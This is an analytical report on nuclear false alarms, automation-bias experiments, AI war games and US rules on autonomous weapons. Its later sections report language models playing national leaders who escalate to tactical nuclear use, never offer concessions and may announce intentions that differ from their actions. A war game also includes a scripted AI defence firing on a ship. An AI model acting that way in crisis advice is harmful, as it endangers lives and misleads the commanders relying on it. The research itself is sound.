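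On 25 January 1995, by contrast, Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising from the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the Russians could see that the rocket was heading away from their territory. Even a perfect sensor would have raised the alarm, so preventing it depended on passing Norway's message to the radar crew.

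### What made the warnings easy to doubt

People who study these cases usually name four things that helped: a second type of sensor, an apparent attack that didn't look like a real one, calm relations between the countries, and enough time to assess the warning.

| Case | Did another type of sensor contradict the warning? | Did the attack look wrong? | Were relations calm? | Time for leaders to decide, had it been real |
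|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | None existed | Yes | No | Under 15 minutes |
| Test data, 1979 | Yes, within a minute | Not much | Fairly | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Yes, at once | Yes | No | A few minutes |
| Petrov, 1983 | Only later | Yes | No | Under 30 minutes |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No, as the rocket was real | Partly | Yes | About 10 minutes |

Calm relations helped less often than the usual account suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits low tension with making people sceptical in November 1979. But people also dismissed the June 1980 alarms, which came within months of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Petrov dismissed his less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

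In each of the four false alarms, the attack looked implausible, another type of sensor showed nothing, or both. The 1979 test data was the most convincing because its designers had meant it to look like a real attack, and people could tell it was false only by checking the sensors. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would be dangerous as a general rule, since an attack meant to kill a country's leaders might use only a few.

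Scott Sagan, an American political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. With two serious false alarms a year, there is about a 7 percent chance that at least one will fall within any particular two-week crisis. The chance may be higher, because armed forces switch on extra sensors and send up more aircraft in a crisis. False warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of them involving NORAD, and hardly anyone knew of them for many years.

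### A model of alarms that outlast the decision window

In the 1980s, Linn Sennott, Michael Wallace and Brian Crissey used probability models to ask how often a false alarm might last longer than the time leaders have to respond. A simple version in the same spirit needs three quantities:

- λ is the number of serious false alarms a year.
- τ is the average time needed to show that an alarm is false.
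- T is the decision window.

If an alarm is equally likely to be cleared up in any given minute, however long it has already lasted, the chance that it outlasts the window is e^(−T/τ). The expected number of unresolved alarms a year is therefore

λ · e^(−T/τ)

The inputs below are illustrative.

| Serious false alarms a year (λ) | Average time to resolve one (τ) | Decision window (T) | Average interval between unresolved alarms |
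|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 74 years |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 years |
| 1 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 years |
| 2 | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 74 years |

Halving the window from ten minutes to five makes unresolved alarms about 12 times as frequent. Halving the number of alarms then cuts that frequency only by half, while halving the time needed to check them returns it to its original level. This supports Horowitz's argument for better warning software.

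Two alarms a year is a reasonable guess, given NORAD's estimate of two or three equipment faults a year and the four threat assessment conferences in 18 months. The two-minute average is much less certain, because the conferences of November 1979 and March 1980 each took about five minutes. If five minutes were the average, an alarm would still be unresolved at the end of even a ten-minute window about once every four years. But officers had usually stopped believing the warning well before the conference ended, so the average time they took to reject a false warning was probably shorter.

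The model also overstates how safe long windows are, because it treats all alarms as equally easy to check. Suppose one alarm in 100 is much harder and takes 20 minutes to check on average, perhaps because one fault affects two sensors. The interval then drops from 74 years to 39 with the ten-minute window, but hardly changes with the five-minute window. Once leaders have enough time for the easy cases, most of the remaining danger comes from rare alarms that are hard to check.

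An unresolved alarm need not lead to war, because leaders can wait until they know more. How readily they would wait depends on whether their forces could survive an attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear policy, argued that the United States weakened its own safeguards in the late 1970s, when it made launching under attack part of its war plans.

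### Did human judgment prevent a war?

Brown drew the usual lesson in 1979, when he praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". This claim is hard to test because only averted disasters are available to study. With the model's 74-year interval, the chance of going 40 years without an unresolved alarm is 58 percent. With the 6-year interval, it is about one in 700. The apparently clean record therefore seems to support the longer interval, but survivors would find the same record after a very dangerous period as after a safe one, because few historians would be left to count an unresolved alarm that had led to nuclear war.

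The record also has more ordinary gaps. The alarm of 28 May 1980 stayed secret for over 30 years, and NORAD did not count its equipment faults. Secrecy probably hides more Soviet alarms than American ones.

Saying that Petrov saved the world exaggerates his part. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues that a report from Petrov would not have launched missiles by itself. Other officers would have had to assess it, and within minutes the ground radars would have shown that nothing was coming. Petrov's decision still mattered, because it spared his superiors a frightening quarter of an hour at a very bad time.

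People also helped cause the alarms. NORAD's superiors refused to pay for a separate test computer, so tests ran on the live system. An engineer chose to make routine test messages look like attack warnings. The Russian official who received Norway's notice did not pass it on.

In 1979 and 1980, people overrode the computer mostly by comparing two displays, which software could have done. A program that blocked any warning unless at least one sensor had detected something would have stopped both alarms. It would not have stopped the alarms in 1960 and 1983, when the sensor itself was wrong. Requiring two types of sensor to agree would have stopped Petrov's 1983 alarm too, but it could also block a real warning if an attacker had already destroyed all the sensors of one type. Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars show that such an attack is a practical concern.

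Engineering fixes also have more lasting effects than vigilance, because they prevent false alarms that officers would otherwise have to dismiss one at a time. The filter installed at Thule stopped the moon from causing any more. After June 1980, NORAD removed the missile numbers from its test messages, so a similar fault could no longer produce a false report of an attack. Nobody can count alarms that never happened, but better equipment has probably prevented more of them than human judgment has.

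The better argument for keeping people involved is that engineers keep failing to foresee the next cause of a false alarm, while a person can notice that a warning makes no sense even when no rule covers the case. At Thule, engineers dealt with false alarms caused by the moon, then electrical interference, then satellites. Later alarms came from test data, a faulty chip and sunlit clouds. Even the GAO, which thought the failures of 1979 and 1980 were preventable, conceded that no system could cover every exception.

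People don't always use their freedom to disregard a warning. On 6 June 1980, Strategic Air Command knew that its screens had shown imaginary missiles three days before, but its crews started their engines anyway. Hart and Goldwater defend sending out the crews as prudent, because bombers would have only minutes to escape a real attack and the step does not automatically send them on a nuclear mission. The command's remedy for poor human judgment was a rule that a computer could also have followed: under most conditions, the duty officer should compare the sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the crews.

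Frequent false alarms can also impair human judgment, because officers may stop believing real warnings. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent this. The people who did well in these cases had dismissed thousands of harmless signals before and had never seen a real attack, so their record shows how well they could reject false warnings but gives no evidence about how well they would have recognised a real one.

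### What carries over to air defence

The crew of a ship or a missile battery has seconds for the checks that NORAD made in minutes. In the earlier example, a ship's crew had about 73 seconds to decide on a slower missile and 17 on a faster one. If it takes two minutes on average to show that a track is false, 54 percent of false tracks would still be unresolved after 73 seconds, and 87 percent after 17. To resolve the same share of false alarms as leaders who have ten minutes and need two on average, the crew would have to average less than 15 seconds for the slower missile and about 3 for the faster one, which is too short to telephone another command post and get a useful answer.

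The officers who doubted a nuclear warning could also wait without losing much, as long as their country could still retaliate later, but a ship's crew that waits for proof of an attack may be hit before the proof arrives.

Scepticism was much safer for NORAD than it would be for a crew in battle. Of the 147 possible threats that officers discussed in 18 months, none was an attack on North America. In the Red Sea, many of the tracks were real missiles and drones. An operator who dismissed every warning as false, as Petrov did with his, would eventually lose a ship. People can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a threat where there is none, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they misread correct data.

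An automated defence can still check a warning against a second type of sensor, provided a machine makes the comparison. It could require a radar track to match a heat signature or the signal from a missile's own radar before firing in automatic mode. That might have prevented the launch at a nonexistent missile in 2003, if Hawley's account is right. The sensors have to be independent. Some missiles give off no signal to compare, so the rule would sometimes stop a ship from defending itself.

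Crews should also be able to see each sensor's readings as well as the computer's overall assessment. In June 1980, the duty officers could doubt the missile count because the same board showed that the sensors had detected nothing. Software that merges all its sources into one threat score would hide that kind of discrepancy. A crew with 17 seconds left may have no time to use this information, but the commander who receives the ship's report and decides how to respond will usually have longer.

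## Experiments and war games on people and machines under time pressure

Experiments and war games can repeat a decision with one part of it changed, such as the duty officer or the time available, which is impossible with real incidents like the false alarm of June 1980 or the shooting down of the Tornado. However, the people taking part know that nobody will die. Some researchers now use AI programs instead of people to play the leaders of hostile states.

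### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice from a machine. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy's. Participants could tell the two apart by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each person judged ten more aircraft. The last five were harder because participants had 7 seconds to answer instead of 10 and more of the aircraft was hidden.

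After most answers, a supposed teammate offered advice. The researchers described this teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the rate varied with their background in the subject. Horowitz and Kahn scored this background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores switched about 20 percent of the time, those with middle scores about 25 percent, and those with the highest scores about 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding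 of it. The estimate for the highest scores is less certain because only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

A bigger problem is that most participants could hardly do the task. They identified 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. Someone who is guessing can reasonably take advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so changing an answer doesn't prove that they trusted the system too much. People who did better on the practice aircraft also changed their answers less often. After AI advice, those who had got all five right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got none right.

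### Cadets and wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

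Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference.

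This is encouraging, but training may not be the reason. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They also recognised the aircraft more accurately, getting 77 percent right during practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. Statistical adjustment can't fully remove such differences, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they haven't proved training caused the result.

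Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that distrust of algorithms was much more common than excessive trust. That figure looks inflated, because it seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. They say it covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but they count 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number expected if every easier round with AI advice were included.

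They also cite the USS Vincennes shootdown as a case of such distrust, saying that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. But according to the inquiry, the crew misread correct data, which is a different failure from rejecting a machine's identification and needs a different remedy.

### Shorter time limits and trained crews

Neither experiment isolates the effect of having less time. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. But in those rounds people had less time and also saw less of the aircraft, and everyone did those rounds last. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to test whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines, because they treat that as already established.

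A direct test would not be expensive. Researchers could show trained operators the same tracks with 73 seconds to decide and with 17, the times a ship's crew had against a slower and a faster missile in the earlier example. To detect a rise in the error rate from 4 to 8 percent, they would need roughly 550 decisions at each time limit, or about 55 operators judging ten tracks at each. They would need somewhat more in practice, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

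The test should also vary what happens if the operator does nothing. In both experiments, participants who did nothing kept their own first answer, whereas in automatic mode an operator who does nothing lets the machine fire. As time runs short and more people fail to respond, the default used in the experiments leads to missed targets, while automatic mode leads to mistaken engagements, even if the operators are equally good. The aircraft experiments may therefore underestimate how often a machine's error would go uncorrected in automatic mode.

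The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It could not measure whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, the situation the Patriot crew at Dhahran faced when their screen showed no missile.

More accurate machines can be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its operator catches nine errors out of ten. Another is wrong in 1 percent of cases, but its operator has come to trust it and catches only two errors out of ten. Errors get through in 1 percent of cases with the first system and 0.8 percent with the second, so cutting the system's errors by 90 percent cuts the errors that get through by only 20 percent.

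Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its subjects were cadets in an introductory course, who have far less experience than a seasoned crew. After the Vincennes disaster, the U.S. Navy started a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which worked with experienced officers on training and on displays that made a track's history easier to see. But the Patriot record is still more useful than either aircraft experiment for judging how far trained crews trust automatic fire.

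### A war game that began with uncrewed ships

A war game can explore how governments respond to an operator's mistake on a single shot. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran such a game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future East Asia that China dominated, with the United States, Japan and South Korea trying to counterbalance it. All sides had AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the team wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions could cause escalation at machine speed.

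Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the moves. The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision aid, with little effect. American and Japanese ships then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences in fully automatic mode, and China only watched. China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.

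China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the two allies, Japan and the United States, sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China then fired missiles at both fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

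RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but its summary doesn't identify the moves responsible. The published sequence of events better supports a different explanation. The automatic missile defences were among the fastest systems in the game, and they provoked no reaction during the exercises. The escalation started with a machine's plan that the other side could not interpret, and grew because attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed to carry little risk. Japan and the United States decided to sink the submarine because they found China's behaviour unacceptable, and the account doesn't suggest that they lacked time to think.

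Players in the game also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, a purpose unrelated to reaction time. This could be dangerous in a real crisis. If a captain switches to automatic mode because missiles are fast, a rival who learns of it may take it as a threat. A rival may also fail to notice a setting that was meant as a warning.

RAND found escalation less likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side of its war game. The Chinese side let machines make more of the decisions while keeping crews in danger, a combination RAND judged the most likely to lead to escalation. However, the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves, so a government might abandon it in a real war.

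This was a single game, and RAND's summary does not give the number of players. Even an outcome with a 5 percent chance could occur in a single game, so one bad ending is not enough to estimate how likely such an ending is. But a single game can reveal a route to war that planners had not imagined, such as a baffling blockade by one ship. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly argues that when a game is played only once or twice, the way players reach their decisions is as valuable as the decisions themselves.

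### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Wong recalls that the first deaths in the game "really raised the temperature". Erik Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, examined this effect more systematically in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He found that players escalated less when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. His comparison is better evidence than RAND's game, in which much else had changed by the time anyone died.

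The finding also fits real events. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The different American responses to the near miss on the USS Gravely and the deaths at Tower 22 follow the same pattern.

Drones could still make a crisis more dangerous overall, because governments send them where they would not send pilots and rivals shoot at them more readily. If losing a crewed aircraft had a 30 percent chance of leading to a deadly reply and losing a drone had a 5 percent chance, losing seven drones would carry about as much risk as losing one crewed aircraft. In RAND's game, the attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft were individually mild but led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

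### Players who insisted on human approval

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has run games on AI and crisis escalation for several years. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a 2026 article by a journalist who took part, describes one of them. Political staffers and China specialists in Washington played senior Chinese military officials advising President Xi Jinping during a standoff over Taiwan. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and fire on its own. The system had been right 95 percent of the time in tests but had never been used in combat.

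In waters with 100 ships and aircraft, a system with that accuracy would misjudge about five. The journalist's group and every other group allowed the system only with a human in the loop, and they kept to this however dangerous the crisis became.

A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing people on board. The article doesn't explain how the system could fire without the final order that the players had required. The malfunction was scripted to make the players deal with the consequences, so it provides no evidence about how often such systems fail.

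The groups' agreement is some evidence that advisers in a capital would be reluctant to give up control, but weaker evidence that a ship's captain would be. The players chose their setting in a conference room, with time for discussion, and the article mentions no ship lost because approval took too long. A crew that made the same choice with a missile 30 seconds away would lose the chance to fire a second shot.

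The article doesn't give the number of games or players. The Hoover script and RAND's question about machine speed were both designed to explore danger. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writing on AI and war concentrates on risks, including flash wars, and neglects the bargaining advantages AI might bring. It would be useful to run a version of the Hoover game in which the AI system saves a ship, to see whether Chinese advisers then recommend a milder response.

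### Language models as national leaders

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play hundreds of war games in the time people need to organise one. Two studies from 2024, which used models that are now out of date, started much of the current debate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries, and most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis over Taiwan, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

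*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in a longer game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

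The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level of escalation. Each model has 14 results because Payne counts both sides when a model played against itself.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
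| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures are alarming, but the design and scoring of Payne's game explain some of them. His scale ranks a threat of a strategic strike above the actual use of a tactical weapon, so a model that went straight to the threat counts as having passed the tactical level even if it had fired no nuclear weapon. The simulation also included random accidents, which always replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games, and accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen very high levels of escalation. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. Claude started no all-out wars, but that isn't very reassuring, since a model with a 20 percent chance of starting one in each game would still avoid it in 14 independent games about 4 percent of the time.

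The lack of concessions is harder to attribute to the scoring. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they chose was to return to the starting position, in 6.9 percent of cases. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

### What a deadline meant in these games

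GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, it escalated past the tactical nuclear level 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it escalated past that level in every game and won six of its eight games against other models. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in an open-ended test may become dangerous when time is limited, and that developers should test models under both conditions.

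That is good advice, but Payne's result doesn't show that models judge worse when they have to decide quickly. The deadline was the last turn of the game, and a model that was losing by then had lost for good. Payne's description doesn't suggest that the models had less time to work out each move. The result is therefore closer to Powell's account of preventive war than to the case of a captain who has seconds to decide. Payne also concedes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the stakes may explain part of the difference.

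In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that a war game's rules affect escalation more than the choice of AI model does. The two analysts, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and avoided it again when one side was given more tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

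They ran each version only a few times, and they admit that they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose several hundred runs with a single model, varying only those two features. More runs would measure any bias in the model more precisely, but would not show that it is a bias. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier, which suggests that the models were sometimes repeating history instead of responding to the game.

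### Asking the same nuclear question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, published their benchmark in August 2026. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about nuclear escalation and 25 each about arms control, non-proliferation and proliferation. The team turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences about threats. They asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

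In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

Part of the apparent contradiction with Payne's results comes from the length of his games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. That is still far below the 64 to 86 percent in Payne's table. His scoring may explain some of the remaining gap, as may an opponent that also escalates. The benchmark can't show a crisis growing because each of its scenarios ends after one answer.

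The study's main strength is that it asked each escalation question five times. All five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. GLM and DeepSeek, which chose nuclear options most often, were also the least consistent. But consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

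The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

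No human experts answered the same questions, so the benchmark can't show whether these rates are unusually high. It also set no time limit, and its fixed options left out some actions a government might take, such as asking for more information.

### Where people and models differ

Human players in the Hoover game kept a person in charge throughout, and Payne's models never made a concession. These results do not prove that people are more cautious, because the two groups faced different decisions and Payne had no human players. Lamparth's study provides a better comparison because experts and models faced the same crisis, although the result still varied with the details of the scenario. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people in research on how leaders would behave.

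The way researchers presented the problem affected both people and models. West Point cadets accepted more advice when they heard that the adviser had passed extensive tests. League and Dawson's AI players went to nuclear war after receiving a more ambitious goal. In a real crisis, someone would have written the description of the warning system and the instructions for any AI adviser long before the first alarm, and their wording could affect the outcome as much as the time available to decide.

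The studies give much less support to the claim that speed itself causes escalation. Horowitz and Kahn changed the difficulty along with the time, RAND's published moves don't show a decision made too quickly, and Payne's deadlines changed what a losing side had to gain by waiting. To isolate speed, a war game would have to run the same crisis with the same forces while giving some teams minutes to respond and others hours.

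None of these models was running an air defence, where a fire-control computer has no option to negotiate or start a nuclear war. A language model is more likely to influence a crisis by summarising reports and suggesting responses to commanders, work that falls within the decision window. This has already begun. According to American officials cited in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, US forces widely used Claude and Maven, a system that combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, when they bombed Iran in 2026. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

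A commander who asks a model for advice only once can't see how much its answer would vary. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42 percent of the benchmark's escalation questions, so a single recommendation could depend largely on chance. Asking the question five times and displaying all five answers would at least reveal the disagreement, and would take little longer if the runs were simultaneous. Nobody has yet tested whether a commander with only a few minutes would pay attention to the disagreement.

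## Military rules, budgets and agreements as evidence of a race for speed

Officials decide long before an attack how much armed forces will leave to machines, and they record many of these decisions in rules, budgets and agreements. These documents are good evidence of what a government permits and wants to pay for, but weaker evidence of its reasons, because officials also write them to impress rivals and persuade legislators.

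### What Directive 3000.09 lets machines do

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It allows weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, though news reports often say otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot.

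Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before any unit receives them. Air defences are usually exempt from this review. A system is exempt if an operator supervises it and it attacks equipment rather than people, in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It must also protect a staffed base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, though the weapon can be elsewhere on the network. A separate exemption covers supervised systems that protect drones and uncrewed ships, and it doesn't require the attack to be fast or large.

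The table applies these rules to some examples.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Supervised gun on a crewed ship, firing automatically at incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised interceptors around a base, firing automatically at a mass of drones | No |
| Drone that attacks only a target its operator has selected | No |
| Drones that search for tanks and attack them without approval | Yes |
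| Supervised air defence that also fires automatically at whoever launched the attack | Yes, as this goes beyond interception |
| Interceptors in orbit that defend the whole country automatically | Probably, as this is hardly "local defense" |

Exempt systems still have to pass tests and a legal review, and a commander who wants to use one for another purpose needs the senior approval first. The exemption makes sense for fast missiles, but some of its terms allow more than they seem to. Supervision means that an operator can stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive doesn't define "unacceptable". The USS Gravely's gun destroyed a missile in 2024 about five seconds before impact. An operator with that little time might prevent a second mistaken shot but probably couldn't prevent the first. The directive calls permitted targets "materiel", which includes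 ships and aircraft in the Pentagon's dictionary, and the exemption doesn't clearly exclude crewed ones.

One approval can also cover many targets. A weapon needs no senior review if its operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, so an operator could presumably approve fire on forty approaching drones at once. Just Security raises the question of what should happen if a formation of tanks scatters after an operator has approved an attack on it, since the software must then work out which tanks still belong to the group. Drones that split up as they approach would pose the same problem and leave less time to solve it.

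The directive does not cover software outside a weapon, such as a program that summarises warnings for a commander. This gap may matter more for crisis stability than the exemption for air defence, because leaders could base a decision about retaliation on such a summary. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software connecting sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver and to submit a yearly account of the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The public learns much less, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Auditors have more access. *The Pentagon's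 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's report that some military AI projects, including weapons, don't closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. By law, it has 30 days to tell the congressional defence committees about any change, so committee members could know of a change that the public has not seen.

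NSPM-11 gives a general direction but doesn't say which paragraphs should change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It appeals to rivalry by accusing competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". But it doesn't mention faster enemy weapons or shorter warning times. The closest it comes is a promise of AI for "time-sensitive" missions.

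A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker reviews could lead to more friendly fire, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident. An ally whose citizens had died might then close its bases to American forces. The shooting down of the Tornado shows that an air defence can mistake an ally for an enemy even when nobody has tricked it.

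A rewrite may change little for air defence, since the existing text exempts supervised interceptors. It would matter more for weapons that search for new targets, because they are the ones that could widen a conflict.

Congress may set its own rules. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. Those data could help fill the biggest gap in the accident record, which covers disasters but few close calls. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's passage uncertain. The office that would check the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

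### Faster buying and faster firing

American officials often talk about speed, but they usually mean the speed of buying weapons. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes three Pentagon memoranda of January 2026 as a "wartime-speed" programme for AI. The AI strategy memorandum argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. This is the reasoning of a race, but it applies to all military AI, not specifically to weapons that fire by themselves.

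Hegseth's counter-drone guidance is also mostly about paperwork. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the memo, published on 2 October, aims to shorten safety reviews and the wait for radio frequencies. It would also cut approval of tested software from months to days or weeks. Vincent (2026) describes in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* a revised version of 5 November, which requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". The correction changed only which lawyers handle the reviews. Neither account suggests that the guidance tells crews to use automatic mode.

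The guidance could still encourage haste, because an official who refuses a request now leaves a record of having created a risk, while one who approves equipment that later brings down a light aircraft leaves no such record. The warning systems Schelling discussed had the same problem, since pressure to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other.

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes it as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. Under a memo of 30 November, a commander must be chosen by 7 January 2027 and the command must start work by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its mission is to build affordable uncrewed forces quickly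 and win "the cost exchange", which means not spending more to destroy a weapon than the enemy spent to make it. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

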